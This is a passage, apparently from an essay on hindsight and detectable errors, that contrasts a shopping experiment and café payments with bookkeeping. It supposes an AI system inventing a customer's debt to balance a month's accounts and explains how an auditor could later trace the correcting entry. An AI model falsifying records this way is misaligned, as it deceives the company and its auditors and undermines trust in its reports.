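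The hindsight in the shopping experiment is closer to the later payments from the cafés than to a reversal, because it shows an outsider that an earlier claim was wrong without creating an equal and opposite error. An AI system that keeps a company's books is an exception. If it invents a customer's debt to make this month's accounts balance, the debt stays in the ledger until someone pays it, writes it off or hides it with another false entry. An auditor can look for that later entry whether a person or a model made the first one.
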